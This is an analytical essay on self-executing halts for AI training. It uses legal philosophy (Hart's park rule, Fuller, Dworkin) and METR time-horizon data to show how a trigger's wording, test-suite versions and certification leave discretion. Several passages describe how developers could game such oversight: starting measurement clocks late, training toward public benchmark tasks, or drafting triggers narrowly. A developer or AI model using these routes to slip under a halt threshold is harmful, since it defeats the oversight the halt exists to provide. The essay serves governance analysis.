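# Hidden discretion in running and certifying tests for self-executing AI halts

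## What a self-executing AI halt is and the decisions it leaves open

A self-executing AI halt is a rule that requires a developer to stop training or deploying an AI model once a stated condition is met, with no further vote or policy decision. Training means producing a model from data and computing power, and deployment means putting it to use, inside the company or with customers. The condition, as worded in the rule, is called the trigger. In a capability halt, the trigger is a test result showing that the model has reached a certain level of ability. That level, or the score that represents it, is called the threshold.

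An invented example of a self-executing halt is "if a model's 50% time horizon reaches 16 hours, training stops". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "50% time horizon" for the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 16-hour horizon therefore succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take such a person 16 hours. This doesn't mean that it can work unattended for that long.

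The alternative is a halt that somebody orders. A company board, a regulator or an international agency receives the test results along with whatever else it wants to know, weighs the danger against the drawbacks of stopping, and decides. Under the specimen rule, the halt depends only on the score. Once it stands at 16 hours, nobody gets to ask whether a rival is about to overtake or whether the safeguards are already good enough. The rule is attractive because a body that weighs each case can be lobbied, but it also stops training when stopping is a mistake.

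Without a vote, somebody still has to produce the 16, and that person has discretion, meaning room to choose between outcomes that the rule does not settle.

### From test to halt in three proposals

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), came close to the self-executing form. Their scheme, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, concerns frontier models, roughly the most capable models of the day. It has five steps:

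1. Developers or outside bodies test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of these tests, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
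4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only if the model reaches certain safety thresholds.

As written, the second step needs no vote, because the pause follows "whenever, and each time" a model fails. But Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail. They call this threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. They want it to be high, because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want it to catch every model that is in fact dangerous, and they treat how to balance the two as an open question. They also don't fix a measure for which models count as "similar", so a developer that hears of a failure elsewhere would have to judge whether the pause applies to its own model.

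The decision to end a pause is left to judgment by design. Alaga and Schuett expect whoever allows work to resume to weigh technical, social and organisational factors case by case, and they write that this actor "will likely need discretion". They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who decides. Under voluntary pausing, each developer faces public pressure and decides for itself when to resume. Under a pausing agreement, developers bind themselves by contract and decide together. With a mutual auditor, one outside body tests everyone's models and gives permission to restart. Under a legal requirement, a regulator makes the decision on the auditor's recommendation.

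The two authors suspect that developers would hesitate to give so much power to a single auditor who had to make subjective judgments, because a pause could cost them millions or even billions of dollars. That is a reason to make the trigger as mechanical as possible, and it rests on the developers' interests as much as on safety.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty in which a halt openly depends on judgment. Government AI safety institutes, or other public bodies, would audit models at intervals during development if their training uses more than a set amount of computing power. If the institutes determine that a model poses an "unacceptable risk", whether from loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use, the member states must make sure that its development pauses. This last step is close to automatic,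 since the proposal doesn't have the states reassess the risk. But the institutes must first judge whether the risk is unacceptable, so this is in substance an ordered halt with a binding consequence.

Scholefield and colleagues had grounds for not resting the halt on a bare score. They describe evaluation as an immature science, in which a change of prompt can shift a result significantly. They also report an argument by Righetti about what a score signifies: a model that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a non-expert to make a biological weapon. (Righetti, as they present him, says that a model "fails" when it lacks the dangerous capability. For Alaga and Schuett a model fails when it has it. A treaty that borrowed the word from one and the tests from the other would stop the wrong models.)

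A treaty can also contain both kinds of halt. States might ban every training run above a fixed amount of computing power and empower an international agency to order pauses in smaller runs if its monitoring finds worrying capabilities. The ban requires no case-by-case judgment, but the agency decides which capabilities are worrying and when a paused run may resume.

### Why a limit on computing power needs less judgment

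*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a flat ban on AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs in training a model. The parties would also regulate systems above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP.

Applying such a limit is largely arithmetic. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ per second, so they reach 10²⁴ operations in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. An inspector who knows the hardware and the schedule can calculate this before the run begins, when there is no model to test yet. The calculation also doesn't require anyone to get the model to perform well.

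Counting compute still requires some judgment. Scholefield and colleagues record a disagreement over whether the count should cover only the main training run or also later enhancement and use of the model. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but his definition gives no rate for converting the lower-precision operations that developers commonly use in training. A drafter could settle each of these points once, in a sentence, before any training begins, whereas capability tests raise new questions with each new model.

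The count does not directly measure capability, which is what the halt is meant to limit. More training compute tends to bring more capability, but this is only an observed regularity, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. A fixed limit therefore lets through increasingly capable models. Miotti's draft accordingly has the parties recognise both thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and meet at least once a year to review the moratorium figure. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. Proposals also differ on the starting figure, and the international ones that Scholefield and colleagues review place the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. Much of the discretion that a compute limit removes from the inspector therefore passes to whoever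 sets and revises the limit. Scholefield and colleagues use compute only as an "initial filter" to select models for people to examine.

Article II of Miotti's treaty contains both sorts of condition. Alongside the FLOP figure, it bans artificial general intelligence, which he defines as human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Two inspectors with the same records would agree on whether a run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could disagree on how many tasks count as a wide variety, because the definition sets no number.

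### What Anthropic requires of itself at a threshold

AI companies also write capability thresholds into their own frameworks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the old arrangement obliged Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

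Even then, reaching a threshold did not by itself stop training. It required stronger safeguards, and training had to stop only if those were missing, so someone had to judge whether the safeguards sufficed. Anthropic had also begun removing automatic steps from the policy well before it changed the pledge. In the 2023 version, a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own triggered a higher safety standard. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more evaluation and faster preparation, because it no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, needed the higher standard. The same revision replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is still far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too conservative. This is a serious objection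 to the specimen rule, because a self-executing halt makes no one responsible for noticing that its number is wrong.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause pledge. According to GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) repeats the company's reasoning that the overall risk depends on all developers. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace of development. So it now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it declines to commit to following the recommendations on its own.

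Two conditional promises to delay remain, both for models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
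- If strong evidence shows that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own risk reduction matches theirs, as far as it can tell.

Before either promise can take effect, someone must judge what counts as clear evidence, a strong argument or a significant lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation has arisen. The chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, have the final say on most decisions.

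People who followed the policy disagree about how firm the old pledge was. The person who led the rewrite at Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong objected that the old pledge had clearly been presented as unconditional. On either reading, Anthropic was free to amend the pledge, and did. If people can rewrite a self-executing halt well before its threshold is reached, they can still decide whether to halt, but they have to decide earlier.

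Anthropic has since chosen to hold back some work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (30 November 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a six-week delay, from November to January, in the early training of the next one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the delay a proactive step and said no safety or security risk had prompted it. The company also announced that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. This waiting period resembles a self-executing rule, but it is triggered by the training of a model rather than by a test result. As for the law, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

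Anthropic therefore has no fully self-executing capability halt in force. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would not create one, because it depends on a finding of unacceptable risk. Alaga and Schuett's scheme could make the start of a pause self-executing, but only after someone had set the threshold.

### Five decisions in one short rule

The specimen rule has its threshold filled in. It consists of a measure, a number and a consequence, with no mention of strong arguments or acceptable risk, and it looks like something a clerk could apply. Between its adoption and the halt, people still have to decide:

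1. what the words of the trigger mean in cases that the drafters did not foresee (legal philosophers call this property of general words open texture);
2. which version of the test suite, the set of tasks and scoring rules, counts;
3. how the evaluator, the person or body that tests the model, runs the test;
4. whether an ambiguous result counts as reaching 16 hours;
5. who certifies that the model has reached the threshold, and so gives the result its effect.

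## Why the words of a trigger still need interpreting

Suppose a developer has a model with a time horizon of 12 hours and runs four copies of it as a team, which divides up each job and checks its own work. The team completes half of the 16-hour tasks. Under the specimen rule, training stops when "a model's" horizon reaches 16 hours, but the drafters never thought about teams. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether the team counts as a model, because people use the word both for a trained network and for the product around it. Someone has to decide, and that decision determines whether training stops.

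Philosophers have studied this problem since the 1940s. They disagree about how widely it applies, and so about how much careful drafting can achieve.

### Open texture and the park rule

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann described open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability", which attacked the view that a sentence has meaning only if observation could conclusively verify it. According to Margalit's *Open Texture*, Waismann argued that no set of rules can fix how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can foresee them all. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* lists some of Waismann's examples, including a gigantic cat and radioactive gold. Our definition of gold is good enough to distinguish it from other metals. But if a chemist found a substance that passed every known test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, the definition would not settle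 whether to call it gold. Waismann's German term was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), William Kneale suggested the English "open texture" to him.

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Highly capable" is vague because speakers already hesitate over the models in the middle, and a drafter can fix that by using a number instead. A term has open texture if it could become vague in some case that nobody has yet imagined, however exact it looks today. *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* distinguishes the two by remedy, since more accurate rules can cure vagueness but not open texture. In the specimen rule, "16 hours" deals with the vagueness of "highly capable", but "a model" still has open texture.

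Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann did not satisfactorily separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Evaluators need to separate them when applying a halt. They can run more tests if they aren't sure that the team of four can do 16-hour tasks, but even knowing exactly what the team can do won't settle whether a team counts as a "model".

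The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term into law, and Bix (1991) traces his use of it back to Waismann's paper. In his best-known example, from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a rule forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to communicate. He calls these its core of settled meaning. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Facts don't come already classified, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word covers the case.

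In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argues that a rule so detailed that it never needs interpreting should not be pursued even as an ideal. Rule-makers don't know all the combinations of facts that the future will bring, and so they have not fully decided what they want. Someone who bans vehicles from a park has decided that peace and quiet is worth the exclusion of cars and buses. They have not decided whether it is also worth disappointing a child with an electric toy car, because they never thought of the toy. The official who eventually deals with the toy has to choose between quiet and the child's pleasure, and that choice makes the aim of the rule more definite.

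Definitions give definite answers, but sometimes bad ones. Hart tries defining "vehicle" as something that people normally use on land and that can carry a person and propel itself. Under this definition the electric toy car is a vehicle and a bicycle is not, whatever anybody wanted. A drafter could likewise define a model as "one set of weights, running as a single copy" (the weights are the numbers that training adjusts). This would settle the case of the team, but it would also exclude from the halt every ability that copies have only in combination, before anyone knew how large those abilities might become. Hart describes this technique as settling questions "in the dark". Rules of interpretation don't remove the difficulty either, since they also consist of general words.

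### Fuller's truck

Lon Fuller replied to Hart's lecture in the *Harvard Law Review* with *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He asks what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Would the truck belong to the core of "vehicle" or to the penumbra?

*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that the example is damaging because the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk. Fuller used it to insist that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. According to Schauer, Fuller would have had little quarrel with the idea of a penumbra; he was attacking the belief that language alone marks out the core.

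Fuller explains easy cases differently. A noisy car must stay out of the park whether the rule is meant to preserve quiet or to protect people on foot, so nobody needs to work out which purpose it serves. Where the possible purposes lead to different results, the case is hard, even if the word is clear. His second example is a law against sleeping in a railway station. At three in the morning, the police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting for a late train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and freed the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expects his reader to say no.

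A similar case could easily come up under a capability halt. Say a model has reached 16 hours, and its developer wants to do one short training run to make it refuse dangerous requests. This is clearly training. If the halt is meant to keep people from making the model more capable, the run is harmless and may be useful. But the run would spoil the study if the halt is meant to give outside researchers time to study the model as it stands. The specimen rule doesn't include a purpose, so whoever decides whether to allow the run must supply one. A run meant to double the model's abilities would have to stop under either purpose, so in that case the rule is as easy to apply as the ban on noisy cars.

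Reading a halt for its purpose can weaken it, though. A developer could argue that the purpose is safety, that its safeguards are excellent, and that its 16-hour model therefore falls outside the rule. If the certifier may accept this argument, the halt again depends on someone weighing risks, which the drafters wanted to avoid. Hart makes the general point against his critics that if the settled core has no special authority, every legal question can be reopened on policy grounds. He was happy for officials to consult purposes in the penumbra, where a rule's words are doubtful. That seems the workable compromise for a self-executing halt, provided the drafters write the purpose down and say that certifiers may use it to settle doubtful words but not to create exceptions in clear cases.

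The compromise leaves some clear cases with bad results. Frederick Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) treats a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it fails to serve its purpose. Such a rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. The specimen rule is both, because it would stop work on a model that could do bookkeeping for long periods but nothing dangerous, and would let through a model with a three-hour horizon and expert knowledge of pathogens. Reinterpreting "model" or "training" can't fix this, because the words are clear in both cases. Officials who made an exception whenever the rule missed its purpose would in effect be applying the purpose directly, and the number would no longer constrain them.

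### "A model", "training" and "reaches"

Like the team of copies, different versions of a model make it unclear what "a model" covers. During a long run, developers save intermediate versions, which they may never release or even test. A customer may adapt a finished model with a little more training, so it differs slightly from the version the evaluator saw. Or a developer may use a large model's answers to train a smaller, cheaper one that can do nearly as much. Counting each version as a new model means testing each one separately, and lets a developer escape a bad result by changing the model a little. But if all versions count as one model, a single result stops work on versions that may be much weaker.

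"Training" has a clear core in the long run that produces a developer's next flagship model. At the margin are a bank's small adjustments to its own copy and the use of a 16-hour model to write exercises for its successor, which changes no weights today but prepares for the run that will. (The developer who writes exercises during a halt is in the position of Fuller's man with the blanket.)

The specimen rule also does not specify whose training stops. On the narrowest reading, only the model that reached 16 hours has to stop training, but if the evaluator tests a model after its training has finished, the halt would stop nothing. On the widest reading, every developer has to stop. Most people would probably take the rule to mean that the developer of that model stops training all its models, but the wording doesn't favour this reading over the others.

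"Reaches" can refer to the moment the model acquires the ability or the moment a test reveals it. Suppose three weeks of training separate the two. If the rule applies from the first moment, the developer has unknowingly broken it for three weeks. If it applies only from the second, the developer can delay the halt by delaying the test. The word also leaves open whether a halt ends once further work has brought the model back down to 12 hours, or continues because the model once reached the threshold.

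A drafter can and should answer each of these questions in a definitions clause. The answers will hold until developers build something the definitions don't fit.

### Final rulings and correct rulings

Someone who decides whether a team counts as a model has a different kind of discretion from someone whose decision nobody can overturn. In "The Model of Rules" (1967), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of "discretion". In the first, officials have discretion when they can't apply a standard mechanically and must use judgment. In the second, they have it when nobody can review or reverse their decision. Dworkin calls both senses weak. In the strong sense, officials have discretion when the authority that empowered them has set no standard that binds them on the point.

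All three kinds of discretion can occur in one halt. An evaluator who has to classify a slightly adapted copy uses judgment, but is guided by the meaning of a word and perhaps by a stated purpose. If no one can appeal against the certifier's statement, the certifier has final authority. And if the rule provides for a test "of the evaluator's choosing" and sets no further requirements, the evaluator has strong discretion over the test. Someone can have one of these powers without another. A junior employee might choose the test freely but be overruled by a manager, while a certifier with final authority might be bound by a detailed standard.

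Drafters can also use the distinction to decide what to change. Better definitions reduce the need for judgment, a right of appeal removes finality, and a written standard ends strong discretion. Dworkin doubted that judges have strong discretion even when no rule settles a case, because he thought legal principles still bind them. Hart thought that officials do choose at the margin of a rule. Their disagreement matters less for a halt than for courts, because a halt's drafters can write the governing principle into the text.

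In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart uses an example from sport to separate finality from correctness. Players who have kept their own score appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. From then on "the score is what the scorer says it is", in the sense that no player's opinion can change the result. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If the scorer records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, the ruling is final but wrong. Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game, "scorer's discretion", which has no rule except what the scorer chooses to award, so a ruling can't be wrong.

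A game of cricket is still cricket after a few bad rulings. But Hart says the game is no longer cricket if bad rulings become frequent and the players keep accepting them, or if the scorer rejects the scoring rule altogether.

Drafters of a halt can choose wording that allows a certifier's decision to be proved wrong. Suppose that training stops "if the horizon reaches 16 hours, as determined by the certifier". If the certifier announces 16 hours when the records show 9, training still stops, but anyone with the records can demonstrate the mistake. Now suppose that training stops "if the certifier determines that the model is too capable". No record could show that the certifier was wrong. The certifier is in effect ordering the halt, so this rule needs the safeguards that people would demand of a board with the same power. The first rule can also become discretionary in practice if certifiers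 repeatedly announce results that the records don't support and everyone accepts them.

### Does a rule move discretion or remove it?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, doubt that any halt can be automatic "in any deeper sense". They want developers to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Each developer would also commit in advance to what it must finish before the next major step, and crossing that line would set off a response fixed beforehand. But rules of this kind, they write, only "relocate" discretion, "into defining, measuring, and verifying the trigger". (Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this sort of decision review.)

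They state the conclusion in a single sentence. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A halt takes effect only when somebody establishes that its condition holds.
2. Somebody has to define the condition. A threshold set too low disrupts safe work, and one set too high lets danger through. A developer that writes its own conditions can draw them so narrowly that they leave out the uncertainties that matter.
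3. Somebody has to measure, and the party under measurement can often shift the figure. A developer could start the building clock late and stop it early, for example.
4. Somebody has to verify the result, and a team that doesn't understand the system can still declare its review complete.
5. At each of these points the wording permits more than one choice, and different choices can lead to different outcomes.
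6. So the rule has not removed discretion. It lies in the defining, the measuring and the verifying.

The material on defining, measuring and verifying comes from other parts of the same paper. Hart's remark that facts don't arrive with labels supports the opening premise. The premise about wording is the one that could be false, because a careful drafter might leave only one permissible choice at some point. Waismann's argument suggests that careful drafting can't do this for every future case, though it might for most.

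If the premises hold, they show that some discretion remains, but not quite that it has moved. A board that orders halts case by case also relies on the discretion of the people who define, measure and verify, because it reads their test results before it votes. Their discretion has more effect under a self-executing rule, because the score determines the outcome, whereas a board can discount a score it distrusts. The discretion to weigh danger against the drawbacks of stopping does move. It passes from the board that would have voted on the result to the drafters who pick the 16, perhaps years earlier. The drafters know less about the model than the board would have known, but they also have less at stake in it.

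Rosenbacke and colleagues give an example in which the move is an improvement. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices pass a level that people set in advance, while they were calm.

Hart gives the main reply to the argument. He grants that every rule has a penumbra but warns lawyers against preoccupation with it, since "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". Most of the time people can see for themselves what a rule requires. Under the specimen rule, anyone can tell how to treat a single released model that scores 2 hours, or 60. Where doubt remains, the question left to decide may be much smaller than the one the rule removed. A board free to choose might keep training because a rival is close behind or because investors are impatient. Someone who has to decide whether an adapted copy is the same model can't openly give either reason.

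A small question is also easier to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep raw logs and timestamps, audit a sample of decisions, and publish every override and every change to the counting rules. An outsider could tell from these records whether a developer started a clock late, which is much easier than judging whether a board gave the right weight to a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

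Hart's claim that a rule has a core of plain cases is weaker for AI halts than for a ban on vehicles in a park. Plain cases, he writes, are the familiar ones that keep recurring in similar contexts, where people generally agree on how to classify them. Cars have been a familiar sight at parks for a century, but a capability halt might take effect once in several years, on a system unlike anything its drafters had seen. Officials would then have few earlier cases to compare it with. Developers also have a strong reason to arrange their work so that it falls just outside the rule's wording, while drivers rarely modify a car to get around a park ban. Doubtful cases will therefore be more common near the threshold, where a halt has to work, than the park example suggests.

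On balance, a rule leaves less discretion than a vote because it narrows the questions people have to decide. The remaining discretion isn't necessarily harmless, since one narrow ruling on the word "model" can keep a whole training programme running. Researchers could measure how narrow these questions are in practice by giving several trained readers the same rule and records and counting how often they disagree.

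### What the number 16 settles

Once everybody agrees on a model's horizon, the number in the trigger settles whether the model has reached it. A model with an agreed horizon of 14 hours, for example, has not reached a threshold of 16. "Greater than or equal to" has no borderline cases, which is a real advantage over "unacceptable risk", the phrase in the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed.

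A number can also be useful when it is partly arbitrary. Hart points out that people could drive on either side of the road, but it matters very much that there is one rule and that everyone can tell what it is. Little may depend on whether the threshold is 15 hours or 16, and developers planning expensive training runs would probably prefer either figure to a dispute. The comparison is imperfect because neither side of the road is the dangerous one, whereas a threshold of 16 hours may be too high.

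Setting the threshold at 16 hours doesn't settle how to produce the score, whether the team of four copies is a model, or whose training stops. It also doesn't make time horizon the right thing to measure. Hart thinks precise rules work best where one easily recognised fact outweighs nearly everything else about a situation. His example is killing, which the law can forbid outright because only a few considerations, such as self-defence, override the importance of protecting life, and legislators can list them. A time horizon probably doesn't outweigh other facts about a model in this way. What the model knows, who can use it and how well its safeguards work may all matter as much.

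## Choosing the test and its version

Before an evaluator runs a test and a certifier compares the score with 16 hours, somebody has to choose the capability to measure, the tasks that represent it, the required success rate and the version of the test suite. These choices can determine whether a particular model triggers the halt. A 5-hour threshold shows this more clearly than a 16-hour one, because METR has published scores for one real model both above and below 5 hours.

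### What the tasks cover

A "time horizon" describes a model's performance on a particular set of tasks, though the term sounds more general. METR's results web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each is self-contained and has success criteria that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a drafter who writes "time horizon" without naming a kind of work could be off by a factor of a hundred or more.

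Tasks from inside an AI company give a much lower figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On those tasks, the agents were still some way below a 5-hour threshold at a 50% success rate. On METR's suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 11 hours 59 minutes by March. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and OpenAI estimates both the task lengths and the success rates. Within OpenAI's own set, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A drafter who included more monitoring tasks would therefore get a higher score from the same agents.

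Drafters who want to keep AI from taking over AI research need tasks that call for judgment. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes some way towards providing them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Tasks like this resemble real research more closely, but their scores depend on a researcher's opinion. Automatic scoring avoids this but leaves much of the judgment untested.

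Hours are also an uneven scale for measuring AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A drafter who saw models go from 3 minutes to 30 in a year could easily misjudge how long the next tenfold increase would take and set the threshold on that basis.

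### One model on both sides of 5 hours

Take the rule "if a model's time horizon reaches 5 hours, training stops". To apply it, METR would estimate how long each task takes a person, have the model attempt each task several times, and fit a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope, β, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

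In December 2025 METR listed Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, at 289 minutes, so training could have continued. At the end of January METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the same, unchanged model at 320 minutes, which would have required training to stop. METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73, removing 15 and altering 53 of the rest. It had also switched the software it used to run the tests, but it attributes only a relatively small share of the changes in scores to that.

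On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its statistics, a penalty that had made the fitted curves too shallow and so inflated the horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For Opus 4.5, any cut of more than 6.25% would take its 320-minute horizon back below 300. METR did not change any tasks or repeat any test runs, so the "version" of a suite has to include the calculation as well as the tasks.

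| Version | Success rate | Horizon of Opus 4.5 | Has it reached 5 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite | 50% | 289 minutes | No |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 50% | 320 minutes | Yes |
| Time Horizon 1.1, after the March correction | 50% | 256 minutes if the cut was the full 20% | No, if the cut exceeded 6.25% |
| First suite | 80% | 27 minutes | No |

The gap between 289 and 300 minutes reflects a tiny difference in ability. On the curve from the first suite, Opus 4.5 had roughly a 49.5% chance of completing a 5-hour task, and the rule requires 50%. METR's confidence intervals were far wider than the gap, at 110 to 1,268 minutes on the first suite and 170 to 729 on the second. The decision rule should specify how to handle scores this uncertain.

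The success rate matters much more than the version. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes. Its 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.58. With that slope, a model would need a 50% horizon of around 53 hours to have an 80% horizon of 5 hours, and METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours. A drafter who changed "50%" to "80%" in the rule would in effect switch off the halt until models became much stronger or their success fell less steeply with task length.

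The right success rate depends on the danger. If the danger is that companies will hand over whole research projects to AI, 80% makes sense, because companies are unlikely to delegate to a worker who fails half the time. But a developer that can run a model ten times and recognise the one good answer doesn't need the model to be reliable, so even 50% may be too strict. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and could be distorted by a few broken ones.

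### The case for freezing

Drafters can prevent the January surprise by freezing the test suite. The rule would name the tasks, human times, scoring rules and statistical code, and nobody could change any of them without amending the rule.

If the test suite were frozen, developers could run the same tests privately, see a halt coming and avoid spending a fortune on a training run they would have to abandon. The people who adopted the rule would also know what they had voted for. Freezing the suite would prevent arguments over its difficulty when they would be strongest. If somebody could edit it later, a developer whose model was approaching 5 hours would have every reason to argue that the tasks were too easy, and a campaigner that they were too hard.

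Fixing the test version also keeps scores comparable. A model tested in 2028 would face the same questions as one tested in 2026, so different questions could not explain a higher score.

### How a frozen suite goes bad

A frozen suite loses its value when the answers get out. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range where the leading models of 2025 scored. Because METR publishes the topic of each task, a company could train towards those topics, perhaps without meaning to. A few tasks can change a score a lot. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that sort of task. A certifier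 with a 10-hour threshold would still have to decide whether to count the public tasks.

Faulty items are a different problem because they can keep a capable model below the threshold. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If a halt had relied on a frozen copy of the set with a threshold of 90%, a model that solved every problem correctly in its own way might have stayed below the threshold because of the faulty tests, while a weaker model that remembered the expected answers might have crossed it.

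Even carefully written tests can contain many errors. Epoch AI, a research institute, wrote FrontierMath to test advanced mathematics, and its corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. METR removed or altered 68 of its original 170 tasks, or 40%, in a single revision. Its reasons included confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that a model could pass by a trick. If the drafters of a halt had specified the launch version of either test, the rule would have included those mistakes.

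Even a suite with no leaks or errors becomes useless once models can do nearly every task in it. Testers call this saturation. The hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath had 43 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September, three months after Epoch published the correction, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

METR has the same problem with its longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 contains 31 tasks that take a person 8 hours or more, and METR timed people on only 5 of them. It estimated the rest, and it thinks 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task labelled 8 hours could easily be a 3-hour task or a 20-hour one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and since May its tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The threshold in the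 specimen rule is also 16 hours, so if the drafters had frozen this suite, they would have tied the halt to a test that becomes unreliable at about the level meant to trigger it.

### What revision lets the reviser do

Someone therefore needs the authority to replace leaked tasks, repair broken ones and add longer ones. But anyone with that authority can also change which models cross the threshold for a halt.

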